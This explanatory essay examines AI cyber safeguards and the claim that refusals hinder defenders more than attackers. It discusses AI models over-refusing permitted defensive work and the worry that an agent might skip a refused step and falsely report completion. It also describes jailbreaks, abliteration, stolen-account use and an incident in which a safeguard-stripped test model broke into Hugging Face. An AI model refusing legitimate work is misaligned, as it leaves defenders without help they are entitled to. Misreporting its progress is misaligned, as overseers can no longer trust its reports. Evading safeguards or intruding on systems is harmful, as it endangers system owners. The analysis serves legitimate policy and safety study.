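# AI refusals and the unequal burden on cyber defenders and attackers

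## How AI safeguards refuse security requests

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can write software, find flaws in it and explain how a break-in works. The companies that run these models restrict that help because intruders can use it as well as the people trying to keep them out. These restrictions are called safeguards, or guardrails, and users mostly notice them as refusals, in which the model or a filter around it declines a request or returns a deliberately weakened answer. Many security professionals make the asymmetry claim, which is that safeguards hinder rule-following defenders more than attackers. They argue that defenders, who do authorised security work, follow the rules and lose the help, while attackers, who seek unauthorised access to systems or data, get it some other way.

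AI safeguards have difficulty with requests that defenders and attackers can word identically, such as asking how a piece of malware stays on a machine after a restart. A technician who has just found the malware on a hospital server needs the answer to remove it, since missing even one of the ways it restarts itself would let it return. The intruder who put it there needs the same answer to judge how long it will survive. Adding "I work for the hospital" does little to distinguish them, because the intruder can type that too.

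Many security requests are dual-use, meaning their content is the same whether a defender or an attacker makes them. Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) quotes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as writing that defensive and offensive work "often rely on the same underlying knowledge and techniques". Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sorts security work into four categories for its filters, and questions about malware can fall into two of them. It lists "persistence", which means malware remaining on a system, under "high-risk dual use", and taking malware apart to study it under "benign use". For the high-risk category, Anthropic separates legitimate from harmful work by asking "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A filter that reads text cannot check the employment contract or signed letter of permission that would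 answer this question.

### The work on each side

Defenders do several different jobs, and safeguards hinder them for different reasons. After a break-in, incident responders find out what the intruder did, remove the intruder and restore the systems. Malware analysts dissect malicious programs to learn what they do and how to detect them. An organisation pays penetration testers to break into its systems, within agreed limits, so that it can fix the weaknesses they exploit. A red team does similar work on a larger scale, acting as a realistic adversary, often without warning the staff it is testing. Those staff, the blue team, monitor logs, investigate alerts and respond to attacks.

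A red teamer's requests look like an attacker's because red teamers carry out attacks, though with permission. Anthropic's description of an ordinary engagement includes getting in by unexpected means, turning a limited account into a more powerful one, moving from machine to machine, and writing an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to gain access. The problem is subtler for blue teamers, who attack nobody but work with material that comes from attackers, such as a malware sample or an intruder's commands in a log.

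### Refusal learned in training

A hosted model runs on servers belonging to its provider or a cloud company, so those companies can filter and record each request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), written before the release of GPT-6 Astra, describes three layers of safeguards: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that monitor the conversation, and later work to detect and disrupt abusive users. Anthropic uses much the same layers and also passes suspicious requests to a weaker model.

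The developer first trains the model on many examples of requests it should decline and requests it should answer, until declining becomes a tendency stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, describes training on deliberately deceptive prompts and in simulated environments where the model operates tools, since a model that refuses in conversation might still do harm while carrying out a task.

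Whether the model refuses depends on the conversation and any files that come with it. Context helps a little, since a request that mentions a ransom demand looks more suspicious than one that mentions a ticket number, but the model cannot check with the user's employer. OpenAI works around this by training the model on a second, stricter boundary, which disallows most of the dual-use help that the standard policy permits. The company assesses the risk of accounts outside the model and switches on the stricter boundary for those it considers higher risk.

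### Classifiers and the safety margin

A classifier is a separate AI system that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model it released on 9 June 2026, describes two stages. A probe monitors all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while working on a request. If the probe flags something, a second language model assesses it, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for Astra, in which fast classifiers pick out text about cybersecurity or biology, and a slower reasoning model compares that text with a list of threats and blocks the worst. Another check can pause an answer partway through while the system examines what comes next.

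Anthropic's four categories show what it wants Fable 5's classifiers to do.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, hiding from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits, persistence | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
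| Benign use | Incident response, log analysis, malware reverse engineering, patching | Allow, with any block probably an error |

Two of these rows disadvantage defenders even when the classifiers make no mistakes. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of what the first row prohibits, such as evading detection, but blocks it anyway because of the harm it can do. The second row covers all the work of penetration testers and red teams.

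Anthropic deliberately accepts some false refusals, meaning refusals of legitimate requests, and its users bear the consequences. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in which classifiers are set to trigger on requests that the company knows are likely benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The filters were also crude at first. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that when its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" in launch week, the biology filter sent the question to a weaker model. Within days, the same question got a normal answer.

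*Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, an Anthropic help page, warns that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. This is awkward for incident responders, because the most alarming text in the conversation may well be evidence that the attacker wrote. That may help explain a mismatch in Anthropic's own documents. Its list of benign uses includes malware reverse engineering, but its *Cyber Verification Program* page, updated in October 2026, says its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

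A block can look like an accusation to the user. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton reproduces the message he got from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to the message, his request appeared to violate the company's usage policy. It included a link for requesting an exception and a suggestion to use an older model if the refusals continued. Anthropic approved him for dual-use work a few days after he applied.

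### Routing to a weaker model

With Fable 5, Anthropic made that last suggestion automatic. When the classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's apps, the system reruns it on Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells the user which model answered. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back, which may set off the same classifier again because the original request is still in the conversation. For companies that build Claude into their own software through the API, the system by default blocks the flagged request and gives a reason. These companies have to set up the fallback themselves.

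Anthropic reasonably argued at the launch that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than an outright refusal. It also reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but that figure is weak evidence of how often defenders trigger them, because it covers everyone who used Fable 5 for anything. Anthropic's help page states that Fable 5 can assist with routine security tasks, "but users should expect high fallback rates".

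Anthropic's system card gives a rough measure of how much the user loses in the switch. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to selected partners. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working exploits, Mythos 5 completed an average of 10.75 of 16 graded steps, while Opus 4.8 completed 5.56. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5, with its classifiers on, performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. ExploitBench tests an offensive skill, but defenders need the same skill to find out whether a flaw in their own company's software is really exploitable.

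Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards. Anthropic blocks both prohibited and high-risk dual-use requests on its Opus and Sonnet models, though approved users can have the dual-use restriction relaxed. A penetration tester whose request is routed from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8 can therefore still be refused. According to Anthropic, the later Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may also route requests to Opus 4.8 if the requests involve generating exploits, penetration testing or scanning compiled programs for flaws. Requests to scan source code stay with the stronger model.

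Users at least learn of these downgrades. Anthropic at first planned to weaken Fable 5's answers on another subject, the development of advanced AI models, without telling anyone, but it dropped the secrecy within days after an outcry, according to Understanding AI. Had it secretly weakened answers to security questions, an analyst who received a thin account of a malware sample could not have known whether the sample was simple or Anthropic had weakened the answer.

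### Accounts, monitoring and bans

The remaining layer monitors users over time. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It may then tighten the account's filters, invite the user to apply for vetted access (a programme that gives checked users a less restricted model), or suspend or ban the account. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar strength for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

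A provider can learn more from a user's history, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits together, than from a single question about exploits. But it still knows less about its customers than one might expect. When the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals at once. It had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody, and Fable 5 came back only on 1 July. OpenAI has had to guess at users' locations. IT Brew (2025) reported on a social media surveillance case in which the company described banning a user who was "possibly using a VPN", a service that disguises where a connection comes from, to reach ChatGPT from China. A provider that can't reliably establish nationality or location is even less able to check whether a penetration tester has a contract.

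OpenAI's system card lists further limits of account-level monitoring. A user can divide a harmful project into steps that are each permissible and spread them across sessions, accounts and products. An attacker can take over a trusted customer's account and benefit from its clean record. When a business customer serves many people through one account, OpenAI can trace behaviour to an individual only if the business passes along an identifier. Monitoring can also flag legitimate work, because a red teamer who does the job properly all week produces the same escalating pattern that monitoring is meant to detect. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain", and gives this as its reason for expanding vetted access.

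### Models on one's own machine

Inspecting traffic, banning accounts and substituting a weaker model all require requests to pass through the provider's servers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where the developer can do none of these things. Cloud companies that host the model and private users can build filters around it, but they don't have to. The refusals learned in training do come with the download, since they are part of the weights.

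Safeguards trained into an open-weight model can be removed, and a model altered so that it no longer refuses is called abliterated. *The Threat Congress Just Saw Isn't New* (Bluhm, 2026) contrasts this with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Jailbreaks work intermittently, and less well as providers patch them, whereas abliteration works on every attempt and is permanent in the copy that people share. Bluhm writes for HiddenLayer, which sells protection against tampered models, so he has a reason to overstate the urgency, but the contrast follows from the safeguards being in weights that anyone with a copy can change.

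Those who make the asymmetry claim point to four routes by which attackers get help regardless:

- Jailbreaks leave the attacker on a hosted model, where each attempt passes the classifiers and may count against the account.
- Stolen access means using a hosted model through someone else's account, key or installed agent, so that the provider sees an honest customer's history.
- Abliterated models put the attacker beyond the provider's monitoring and remove the trained refusals as well.
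- Foreign open-weight models, such as the Kimi series from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, come from developers that American providers' policies do not bind.

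## The argument that safeguards bind only the defenders

The existence of these four routes does not by itself establish the asymmetry claim. An attacker's way round a safeguard might be slow or expensive, or lead to a much weaker model, and the safeguard would then still be hindering attackers. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Defenders need help with dual-use requests.
2. Defenders keep to the rules of AI providers.
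3. Safeguards refuse some of the defenders' requests.
4. Attackers can get help of similar quality some other way, at low cost.
5. Safeguards therefore slow defence more than attack.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) bases this argument on the records of a college competition in which students defend live systems against professional red teams. The students had permission for everything they did, so every refusal they met was a false refusal. The researchers, who work at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, conclude that safeguards create "asymmetric friction". But they measured only the effect on defenders. They assume in one place that attackers use tools without safeguards and in another that attackers use jailbreaks, and these two options may differ a good deal in price and quality.

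Hardly anyone disputes that defenders need dual-use help and sometimes fail to get it. Anthropic deliberately refuses some of them as a safety margin. Most professionals also follow the rules, as the argument assumes, but those rules restrict them less than it suggests. A security firm that uses a stolen account to finish a malware report is committing a crime, and one that jailbreaks its provider's model may lose the account it uses every day. But an American provider's rules don't stop the same firm from downloading another developer's open-weight model.

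Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, made this argument in July 2026 after an AI agent broke into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its responders first sent the attack logs to hosted models, whose safeguards blocked them. They finished the analysis on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face called this "the asymmetry problem". It did not yet know which model the agent ran on, but argued that no usage policy had bound the attacker, whichever model it was.

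Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the incident had happened during one of its model evaluations. The intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model whose safeguards the testers had removed. The breach is good evidence that safeguards can fail a defender in an emergency, but it provides very little evidence about the help criminals can get, because they couldn't use that model.

Hugging Face's solution also poses a problem for the argument. Defenders can use open-weight models too, so if these are nearly as good as the restricted ones, safeguards do little more than make defenders switch. If open-weight models are much worse, attackers who rely on them are also at a disadvantage. The asymmetry holds only if something keeps defenders, but not attackers, from using these models.

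Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, points out in *The Safety Penalty* that most security teams can't run a large model themselves. Buying the processors can take months, and few teams employ anyone who knows how to operate such a system. Hugging Face could switch quickly because hosting open-weight models is its business. Attackers need processors too, but they can rent them under a false name, and they don't have to persuade a legal department to accept Chinese software.

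### Putting numbers on the burden

A rough calculation helps to show which quantities matter. For defenders:

*burden = requests × refusal rate × time lost per refusal*

For attackers, who may avoid refusals altogether:

*burden = price of the cheapest route + work lost because that route is less capable*

Suppose a ten-person security team works a combined 4,800 minutes a day and sends 500 requests to a hosted model. If the model refuses 10% of them, and someone spends 10 minutes rewording each refused request or doing the work by hand, the team loses 500 minutes a day, or about a tenth of its working time. A 10% refusal rate is plausible, since Campbell and colleagues measured 12.2% across three models from 2024.

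Suppose a criminal group of the same size wants the same amount of help. One member spends seven hours finding a bypass, an average of 14 minutes a day over the 30 days it works before the provider closes it. If the bypass gives the group the same model that the defenders use, the defenders lose about 36 times as much time as the attackers.

Suppose instead that the group's route leads to a weaker model, which completes only half the tasks that the restricted model would. The group then has to do 250 tasks a day by hand. At 10 minutes each, these take 2,500 minutes, and the route itself takes another 14, so the attackers now lose five times as much time as the defenders.

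| Group of ten | Minutes lost per day | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders, with 10% of requests refused | 500 | 10.4% |
| Attackers, with an equally capable model | 14 | 0.3% |
| Attackers, with a model that completes half the tasks | 2,514 | 52.4% |

The time needed to build a bypass hardly matters here. Even if the provider closed the bypass every night and the attackers had to spend seven hours on a new one every morning, they would lose 420 minutes a day, which is still less than the defenders lose. The capability of the attackers' model matters far more. With the original 30-day bypass, the attackers become worse off than the defenders once their model fails on just under 10% of tasks.

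That is almost exactly the defenders' refusal rate, because attackers lose as much time on a task the weaker model can't do as defenders lose on a refused task. When the bypass takes little effort, the asymmetry claim depends on whether safeguards deny defenders a larger share of their work than attackers lose by using a worse model. The attackers' share depends on the capability lag, so it can change whenever a developer releases a new model.

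Ten minutes is a convenient average, but some refusals have much worse consequences. Hugging Face estimated that AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days, so a team without a second model might have lost those days. Campbell and colleagues worry especially about autonomous defensive agents. A person can reword a refused request, but an agent might skip the step and report that it had finished, leaving the system exposed. For attackers, a whole break-in fails if it depends on an exploit that neither their weaker model nor anyone in the group can write.

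### Attackers who give up

Some attackers will give up rather than spend seven hours bypassing the safeguard, but the calculation assumes that they all carry on. Seven hours is little time for a group that will use the bypass for a month, but a teenager who wants three hours of help would spend longer getting past the safeguard than using the model.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, considered the closely related problem of whether publishing AI research helps the people who would misuse it. They argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who are skilled enough to apply the research but could not have discovered it themselves. By the same reasoning, safeguards should make the most difference to people who could carry out an attack with a model's help but can't get past its refusals. State-backed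 hackers are probably too capable for safeguards to stop them, and someone who couldn't use the model's answer poses little danger with or without safeguards.

Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against looking only at the most capable wrongdoers. This is a fair criticism of many versions of the asymmetry claim, which tend to imagine a competent and determined attacker. Still, nobody knows how many people are in the middle group, and it can shrink quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe list sharing among potential attackers as one way knowledge spreads without publication. If one skilled person finds a bypass and sells it, the buyers no longer need the skill. Refusals may also stop inexperienced defenders, such as a school's only technician, where a large security firm would find a workaround.

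Safeguards may also deter attackers by exposing them to detection. Anyone who uses a hosted model leaves a record with a company that can read it, close the account and go to the police. Closing the account adds little to the attacker's burden in the calculation above, because it only shortens how long the bypass works. Arrest would harm the attacker far more, in a way that minutes of lost work don't measure.

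Many attackers evidently accept the risk of being watched by a model's provider. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a Talos study of chat logs and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. Hackers of all skill levels were using mostly closed models, and they bypassed the safeguards easily. This supports the premise that attackers have an easy way around safeguards, but it is in tension with Talos' argument in its "safety penalty" essay that attackers don't need jailbreaks because they can choose a model that won't refuse. If unrestricted models served these hackers equally well, they would have little reason to use models whose providers can watch them. They may prefer closed models partly because they are more convenient, and perhaps also because they are better.

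Such logs can't establish how much refusals deter attackers, because they leave out people who gave up after a refusal or two.

### Unequal burden, net harm and open weights

An unequal burden does not imply that safeguards do more harm than good or that developers should release their models' weights openly, though people who make the asymmetry claim often go on to claim both.

Comparing burdens shows who loses more time, but to know whether safeguards do net harm, one also has to know what would have happened without them. Suppose they delay a thousand security teams by an hour each and discourage one person who would have shut down a hospital's computers. Nearly all the burden falls on defenders, yet the safeguards may well be worth having. Conversely, in the last row of the table, attackers lose five times as much time as defenders, but if there are a hundred security teams for every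 criminal group, the delays to defence could still do more damage in total.

Even if safeguards do net harm, it doesn't follow that developers should release weights. A provider could instead loosen its filters or check who its users are, and reverse the decision if it went badly. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a developer can't reverse a release of weights, because it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The paper also describes benefits of open weights that have little to do with refusals, including scientific research, competition, and the ability to keep sensitive data on one's own machines. Someone could therefore reject the asymmetry claim and still favour open release.

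Hugging Face claimed only that the burdens were unequal. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, but added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Campbell and colleagues want developers to measure refusals of legitimate requests alongside compliance with harmful ones, and warn that ignoring either may increase real-world harm. In *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don't have*, Milner and Weinberger of the security company Echo call safeguards necessary, even though they can produce a "structural imbalance". They also deny that Hugging Face's experience proved open systems to be inherently better.

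Cisco Talos' follow-up, *Sorry, I can't help with that*, goes further, arguing that each organisation should control the safeguards on its own security tools. The writer is "not opposed to guardrails" but suspects that where they are placed matters more than what they are. With that control, a security team could lift a particular restriction during an investigation and restore it afterwards. This gives attackers nothing new if the model's weights are already public. For the same reason, the argument doesn't support releasing the weights of a stronger model.

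Others drew much broader conclusions from the breach. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open source is the fastest way to give all defenders the capabilities that attackers have. This view suits his business interests, since his company is built on open models, but he also has first-hand experience of the problem. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, wrote on X that there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models will do anyway.

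Six years earlier, Shevlane and Dafoe had answered arguments like Sacks's. Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise every group can use the next one as its excuse. Their answer is persuasive when the groups belong to one community that can agree on norms. It is weaker if American companies have no influence over what Chinese developers release, because American restraint may then only change which model attackers use.

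Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, makes the most direct argument for open weights from the burden on defenders. Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) presents the breach as a clear example of how open models make defence easier and so increase safety. He still thinks models should refuse clearly criminal requests. But the breach supports only the narrower conclusion that one defender, Hugging Face, benefited from a model whose weights were already public. It can't show whether releasing the next, stronger model would help defenders more than attackers.

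### Earlier disputes over dual-use technology

Security professionals have made versions of this argument since at least the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of strong encryption so that police and intelligence agencies could read criminals' messages. Living Internet's *Pretty Good Privacy (PGP)* quotes Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the PGP encryption program: "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy."

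The strength of encryption depends partly on the length of its key in bits, and each additional bit doubles the time needed to try every possible key. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001), the government generally prohibited exports with keys longer than 40 bits until December 1996, when it raised the limit to 56. A month later, somebody broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but many companies didn't want to develop separate products for export, so the limits affected domestic users too.

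Opponents of the export controls argued that criminals could easily buy strong encryption from other countries. Wolfe, in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, called the controls "futile" because foreign products were as good as American ones or better. George Washington University's 1999 *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* found more than 800 products from 35 foreign countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. Supporters of the controls conceded that such products existed, but replied that few people used them and that the government could at least restrain their spread. The reply about casual attackers is much the same. In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would relax most of the controls, and the university describes its survey as arguably one of the causes.

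The opponents of encryption controls had an advantage that today's critics of AI safeguards may lack. If foreign encryption was as good as Wolfe believed, a criminal who used it lost nothing, so the controls burdened only people who obeyed them. An open-weight model may be worse than a restricted one, depending on the task and when they are compared.

A dispute that began in 2013 is closer to the present one because it concerned hacking tools. That year the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, agreed to control products that generate, deliver or operate "intrusion software". It defined this as software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections, and then extracts data or changes how a program runs. Bratus, Locasto and Shubina (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions … Put Security Research and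 Defense At Risk*, objected that ordinary software does these things too. Their example was Detours, a Microsoft library for changing how programs behave while they run, which developers use for debugging and malware authors use to insert their own code. They also expected the controls to widen the gap between organisations that could afford to comply and those that could not, such as small companies and independent researchers.

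The US government proposed its version in May 2015, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). The rule would have required a licence to export the controlled products anywhere except Canada, and it expressly included penetration-testing products. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, estimated that the company would need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, to cover its engineers' emails and bug reports, and argued that the rule would make it harder for Google to defend its users. Zetter (2015) reported that critics compared the proposal to the encryption controls of the 1990s. Privacy International was less alarmed, maintaining in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the controls did not restrict research into exploits or even their sale.

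The government largely accepted the complaint about the burden and narrowed the controls, but did not remove them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) recounts that the United States renegotiated the agreement in 2016 and 2017 in response to almost 300 comments. The new text exempted technical information that people exchange to report software flaws or respond to incidents. The American rule that followed allowed most other exports without a licence, unless the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use the product on a system without its owner's authorisation. Officials could reasonably expect exporters to know something about their customers, which is harder to expect of an AI company that answers millions of strangers.

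With AI models, the dispute turned to how much a release adds to existing danger. Kapoor and colleagues call this the "marginal risk" and assess it in six steps. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The analyst can also compare open models with closed ones, but must then account for the ways people get past closed models' safeguards instead of assuming those models are safe. Kapoor and colleagues caution that the method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits.

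Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on software that automatically finds flaws in other software, and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. In early 2024 they knew of no attackers who had used open models successfully for this purpose. AI models have improved so much since then that the finding has little bearing on current ones. Kapoor and colleagues also assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws. That assumption is still important because people who make the asymmetry claim deny it.

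## Tests of how often models refuse defensive work

Refusals put defenders at a real disadvantage only if they are frequent or affect important work. Campbell and colleagues measured both in the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, the student contest on which they base their argument. Their dataset contains 2,390 conversations, each made up of one question and the answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

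The researchers wrote a program that searched each answer for phrases typical of refusals, such as "I can't help". They counted deflections and vague answers as well as outright refusals. They also used searches to sort the questions by task and to flag those that contained one of 11 attack words, such as "exploit" or "payload", or a statement of authorisation, such as "blue team" or the competition's name.

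| Questions | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Answered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Answered by GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Answered by Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With attack words | 30.5% |
| Without attack words | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
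| Log analysis | 0% |

System hardening (changing a computer's settings to make it harder to break into) and malware analysis have the highest refusal rates in the table, yet Anthropic now says its classifiers should allow both. The competition permitted everything the students asked about, but a provider might reasonably have refused some of it. For example, one student asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network.

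### Meaning, attack words and permission

Campbell and colleagues also trained simple predictors of which questions the models had refused. They scored each predictor by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refused question above a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A predictor that used only an embedding of each question, a list of numbers representing its meaning, scored 0.827. One that used only which model had responded scored 0.623, and one that used only the presence of attack words and statements of authorisation scored 0.572.

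Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models refuse questions whose meaning is close to something harmful, regardless of wording. On average, the models refused 32.7% of the ten questions closest in meaning to a refused question, compared with 12.3% of the ten closest to an answered one. If this explanation is right, defenders can't avoid refusals just by choosing milder words, because a question about removing malware will usually be close in meaning to one about installing it.

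The keyword predictor did badly partly because attack words are rare. The published percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 questions contained one, and that these questions account for about 36 of the 291 refusals. A predictor based only on these words would miss the other 255, however strongly the words affected the models. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, still blames the refusals mainly on vocabulary, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that about seven in eight refused questions contained no attack words. He adds that students who described damage already under way seemed to get slightly more help.

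Surprisingly, students who said they had permission got nearly twice as many refusals as those who did not. The researchers suggest that mentioning permission may mark a request as sensitive, or that models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too. A simpler explanation is that people mention permission when they ask for something that sounds bad. To test this, the researchers had a language model rewrite questions to remove the mention of permission, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

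That is a drop of only about ten refusals, and the test may exaggerate it. The paper describes rewriting the refused questions. If the researchers did not retest the answered ones too, the rate could only fall, and some of the refused questions might have been answered on a second attempt without any change. The highest refusal rate in the paper, 50%, was for questions with both attack words and a statement of authorisation, but the paper's other percentages imply that this group contained about ten questions.

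A later experiment found no clear effect from telling models that their work was authorised. Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, told open-weight models that they were working in an isolated environment for an authorised security evaluation. With this statement, a DeepSeek model succeeded at 24 of 78 web-hacking tasks instead of 17, while a GLM model's successes fell from 23 to 21. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance. Since the experiment measured successes, it can't show whether the statement changed how often the models refused.

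### Weaknesses of the competition study

Three of the researchers checked their refusal detector by reading 200 answers. The program had labelled half of these as refusals, but the readers counted only 35% as refusals, so the paper describes its published rates as upper bounds. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the sample can't have been representative. At a refusal rate of 12.2%, the program would have flagged about 24 of 200 answers, not 100. The published agreement figures imply that the readers rejected 35 of the 100 flagged answers and found five refusals among the 100 unflagged ones. If these error rates hold for the whole dataset, the mistakes almost cancel out and the overall rate is about 12.3%. Five answers are very few to extrapolate from, so the true rate could be a few percentage points higher or lower.

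The detector's mistakes are a bigger problem for the comparisons between kinds of question. It counted phrases such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for" as signs of refusal, but a helpful answer about malware may well contain them. This could have inflated the refusal rates for malware analysis and for questions with attack words.

The questions with and without attack words are also mostly different questions, although Campbell and colleagues call the two groups "semantically equivalent". A question that mentions a payload is probably about something more dangerous than one that doesn't. An appendix describes a plan to rewrite questions without the attack words, which would have been a fairer test, but the only rewriting result in the paper concerns authorisation.

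It is also unclear whether every model received the same questions. The total of 2,390 isn't divisible by three, so the dataset can't contain exactly one answer from each of the three models to every question. Some of the gap between Claude and Llama could come from differences in what the students asked them. If most questions did go to all three models, the similarity result is less impressive, because the question most similar to a refused one would often be the same question put to another model.

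The researchers say they compared each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but they don't report the result, so it remains unknown whether the refusals hurt the students' defence. A student who met a refusal could have reworded the question, looked up the answer or asked a teammate. This could have taken only seconds, or long enough for the team to lose a server.

Campbell acknowledges that none of the questions came from attackers, yet writes that attackers "face no equivalent constraints". An attacker who asked the same models the same questions would presumably have received similar refusals.

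### Refusals by newer models

The three models are from 2024, so their refusal rates are out of date. None of the later tests discussed here uses the competition questions, so the results can't be compared exactly, but the later tests suggest that Anthropic's models now refuse little legitimate security work when the company's filters are not applied.

Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested the underlying model without those filters and published the results in September 2026. It gave the model 61 benign and dual-use security requests, such as testing websites for vulnerabilities, and repeated each one ten times. The model helped 98.4% of the time. When given 61 malicious requests, it refused 90.3% of the time.

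The filters have been less consistent. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic acknowledged that a new classifier flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Claude Opus 5, released about three weeks later, had looser filters that let anyone search source code for flaws. To compare the two models' filters, Anthropic sampled security conversations from older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Opus 5's filters blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's. Anthropic later found that Fable 5.1's filters blocked more than Opus 5's but fewer than Fable 5's.

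Opus 5's filters still caught nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's. Some of the earlier false refusals therefore seem to have added very little protection, at least against the kinds of misuse that Anthropic tested. OpenAI also reports fewer unnecessary refusals from GPT-6 Astra than from its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but this result covers harmless requests in general and may not hold for security work.

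*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) provides the most useful evidence for comparing defenders with attackers, because it tested the same models on defensive and offensive work. The defensive test has 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection, which the models answer by searching security logs. The offensive test has 39 hacking puzzles, in which the models must find a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking into a program or website or by defeating the text's encryption. Each model attempted every question and puzzle three times.

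| Model | Puzzle attempts refused (of 117) | Puzzles solved | Investigation attempts with a refusal (of 93) | Investigation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | 5 | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 0 | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 0 | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | 0 | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 76.2% | 2 | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash (open-weight) | 0 | 86.4% | 0 | 73.0% |

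Refusals had almost no effect on the investigators' results in this test. A defender who switched from Opus 4.8 to DeepSeek to avoid them would have lost far more by using a weaker model. The size of that difference is uncertain because the incidents are old and public, and Opus 4.8 earned half the points from the questions alone, without seeing any logs.

These results don't show that refusals of defensive work have fallen in general. Searching logs was the only task in the competition results table that the 2024 models never refused, and Kassianik and colleagues didn't test hardening or malware analysis. Logs from a live attack may also trigger filters more easily than those from an old training exercise, as Hugging Face's responders found.

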